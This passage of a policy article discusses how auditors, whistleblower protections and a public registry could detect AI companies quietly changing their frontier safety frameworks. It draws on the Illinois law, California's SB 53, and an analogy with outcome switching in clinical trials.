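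The Illinois law will require audits from 2028. The auditor must be independent, understand frontier model safety, and explain each way the company failed to comply. The company then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions, and send it to the state. California considered a similar requirement. An Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 describes annual audits starting in 2030, so that enough auditors could enter the field. The final law only requires companies to describe how they use third parties.

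Zhu warns that an auditor who reads only the current framework will accept every earlier unannounced change as the standard. The Missile Defense Agency's auditors face the same problem if the agency lowers its yearly goals. Auditors under the Illinois law could avoid it because they have to check compliance with the whole law, including the rule on publishing modifications. To do that properly, they would need last year's framework as well as this year's.

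Employees may know about a change that was never written down. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report violations or serious dangers, but other engineers who notice a problem may not qualify. From January 2027, the state attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of such reports. Illinois will also prohibit retaliation and require large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anthropic and G42 had already promised anonymous channels in their frameworks, and Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

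### Switched outcomes in clinical trials

Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for longer. Before a clinical trial starts, they are supposed to register in a public database the outcomes they will measure, such as deaths within a year. Otherwise they could measure many outcomes and report only the ones that look good. If a drug does nothing and researchers test 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one apparent success is about 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64).

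In the COMPare project, published in 2019, Ben Goldacre and colleagues at Oxford compared the outcomes reported in 67 trials from five leading medical journals with those each team had specified in advance. In 58 of the trials, or 87 percent, they found discrepancies serious enough to write to the journal. On average, the teams correctly reported 76 percent of their primary outcomes and 55 percent of their secondary ones, and added about five new outcomes per trial without disclosing the change. The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters.

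The 87 percent is not comparable with Zhu's 64 percent, because Goldacre's team counted trials with at least one serious problem and Zhu counted individual changes. Comparing how the records are kept is more useful. A public registry keeps dated entries that researchers cannot quietly replace, while an AI company keeps its framework on its own website. A registry of frameworks would have preserved Meta's first version 1.1 without help from the Internet Archive. It could still let companies change their rules, just as researchers can change a trial's outcomes for good reasons if they declare the change. But COMPare also shows that a registry achieves little unless someone checks it and journals or regulators act on the findings.

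### When the wording stays the same

All these methods work poorly when a company changes what a threshold means without changing its wording. Suppose a framework sets a threshold at doubling the speed of AI research. In the first year, the company measures speed by asking its researchers and gets a factor of 2.1. The next year it counts completed experiments instead, and the same model scores 1.6. If the ratio between the two measures stays the same, a model would now need to score about 2.6 on the old measure to cross the threshold (2 × 2.1 / 1.6).

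Zhu's method would find no change, because the text is identical. The framework's score would stay the same, and the company would have no modification to publish under California's law. An auditor could truthfully report that the company had measured the speed and applied its threshold. The new method might be better, since researchers can misjudge how much AI helps them, but outsiders would not know there was a change to assess.

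An employee could reveal such a change, and so could an outside reviewer with access to the company's internal data, such as METR had when it examined Anthropic's claims about automated research. The reviewer would need to see how the company reached both its earlier judgments and its latest one. Companies could make this easier by keeping a few older models as fixed reference cases. Whenever they changed a test, they would run the old and new versions on those models and publish both results. In the example, the drop from 2.1 to 1.6 would show that the standard had changed even though the framework's wording had stayed the same.
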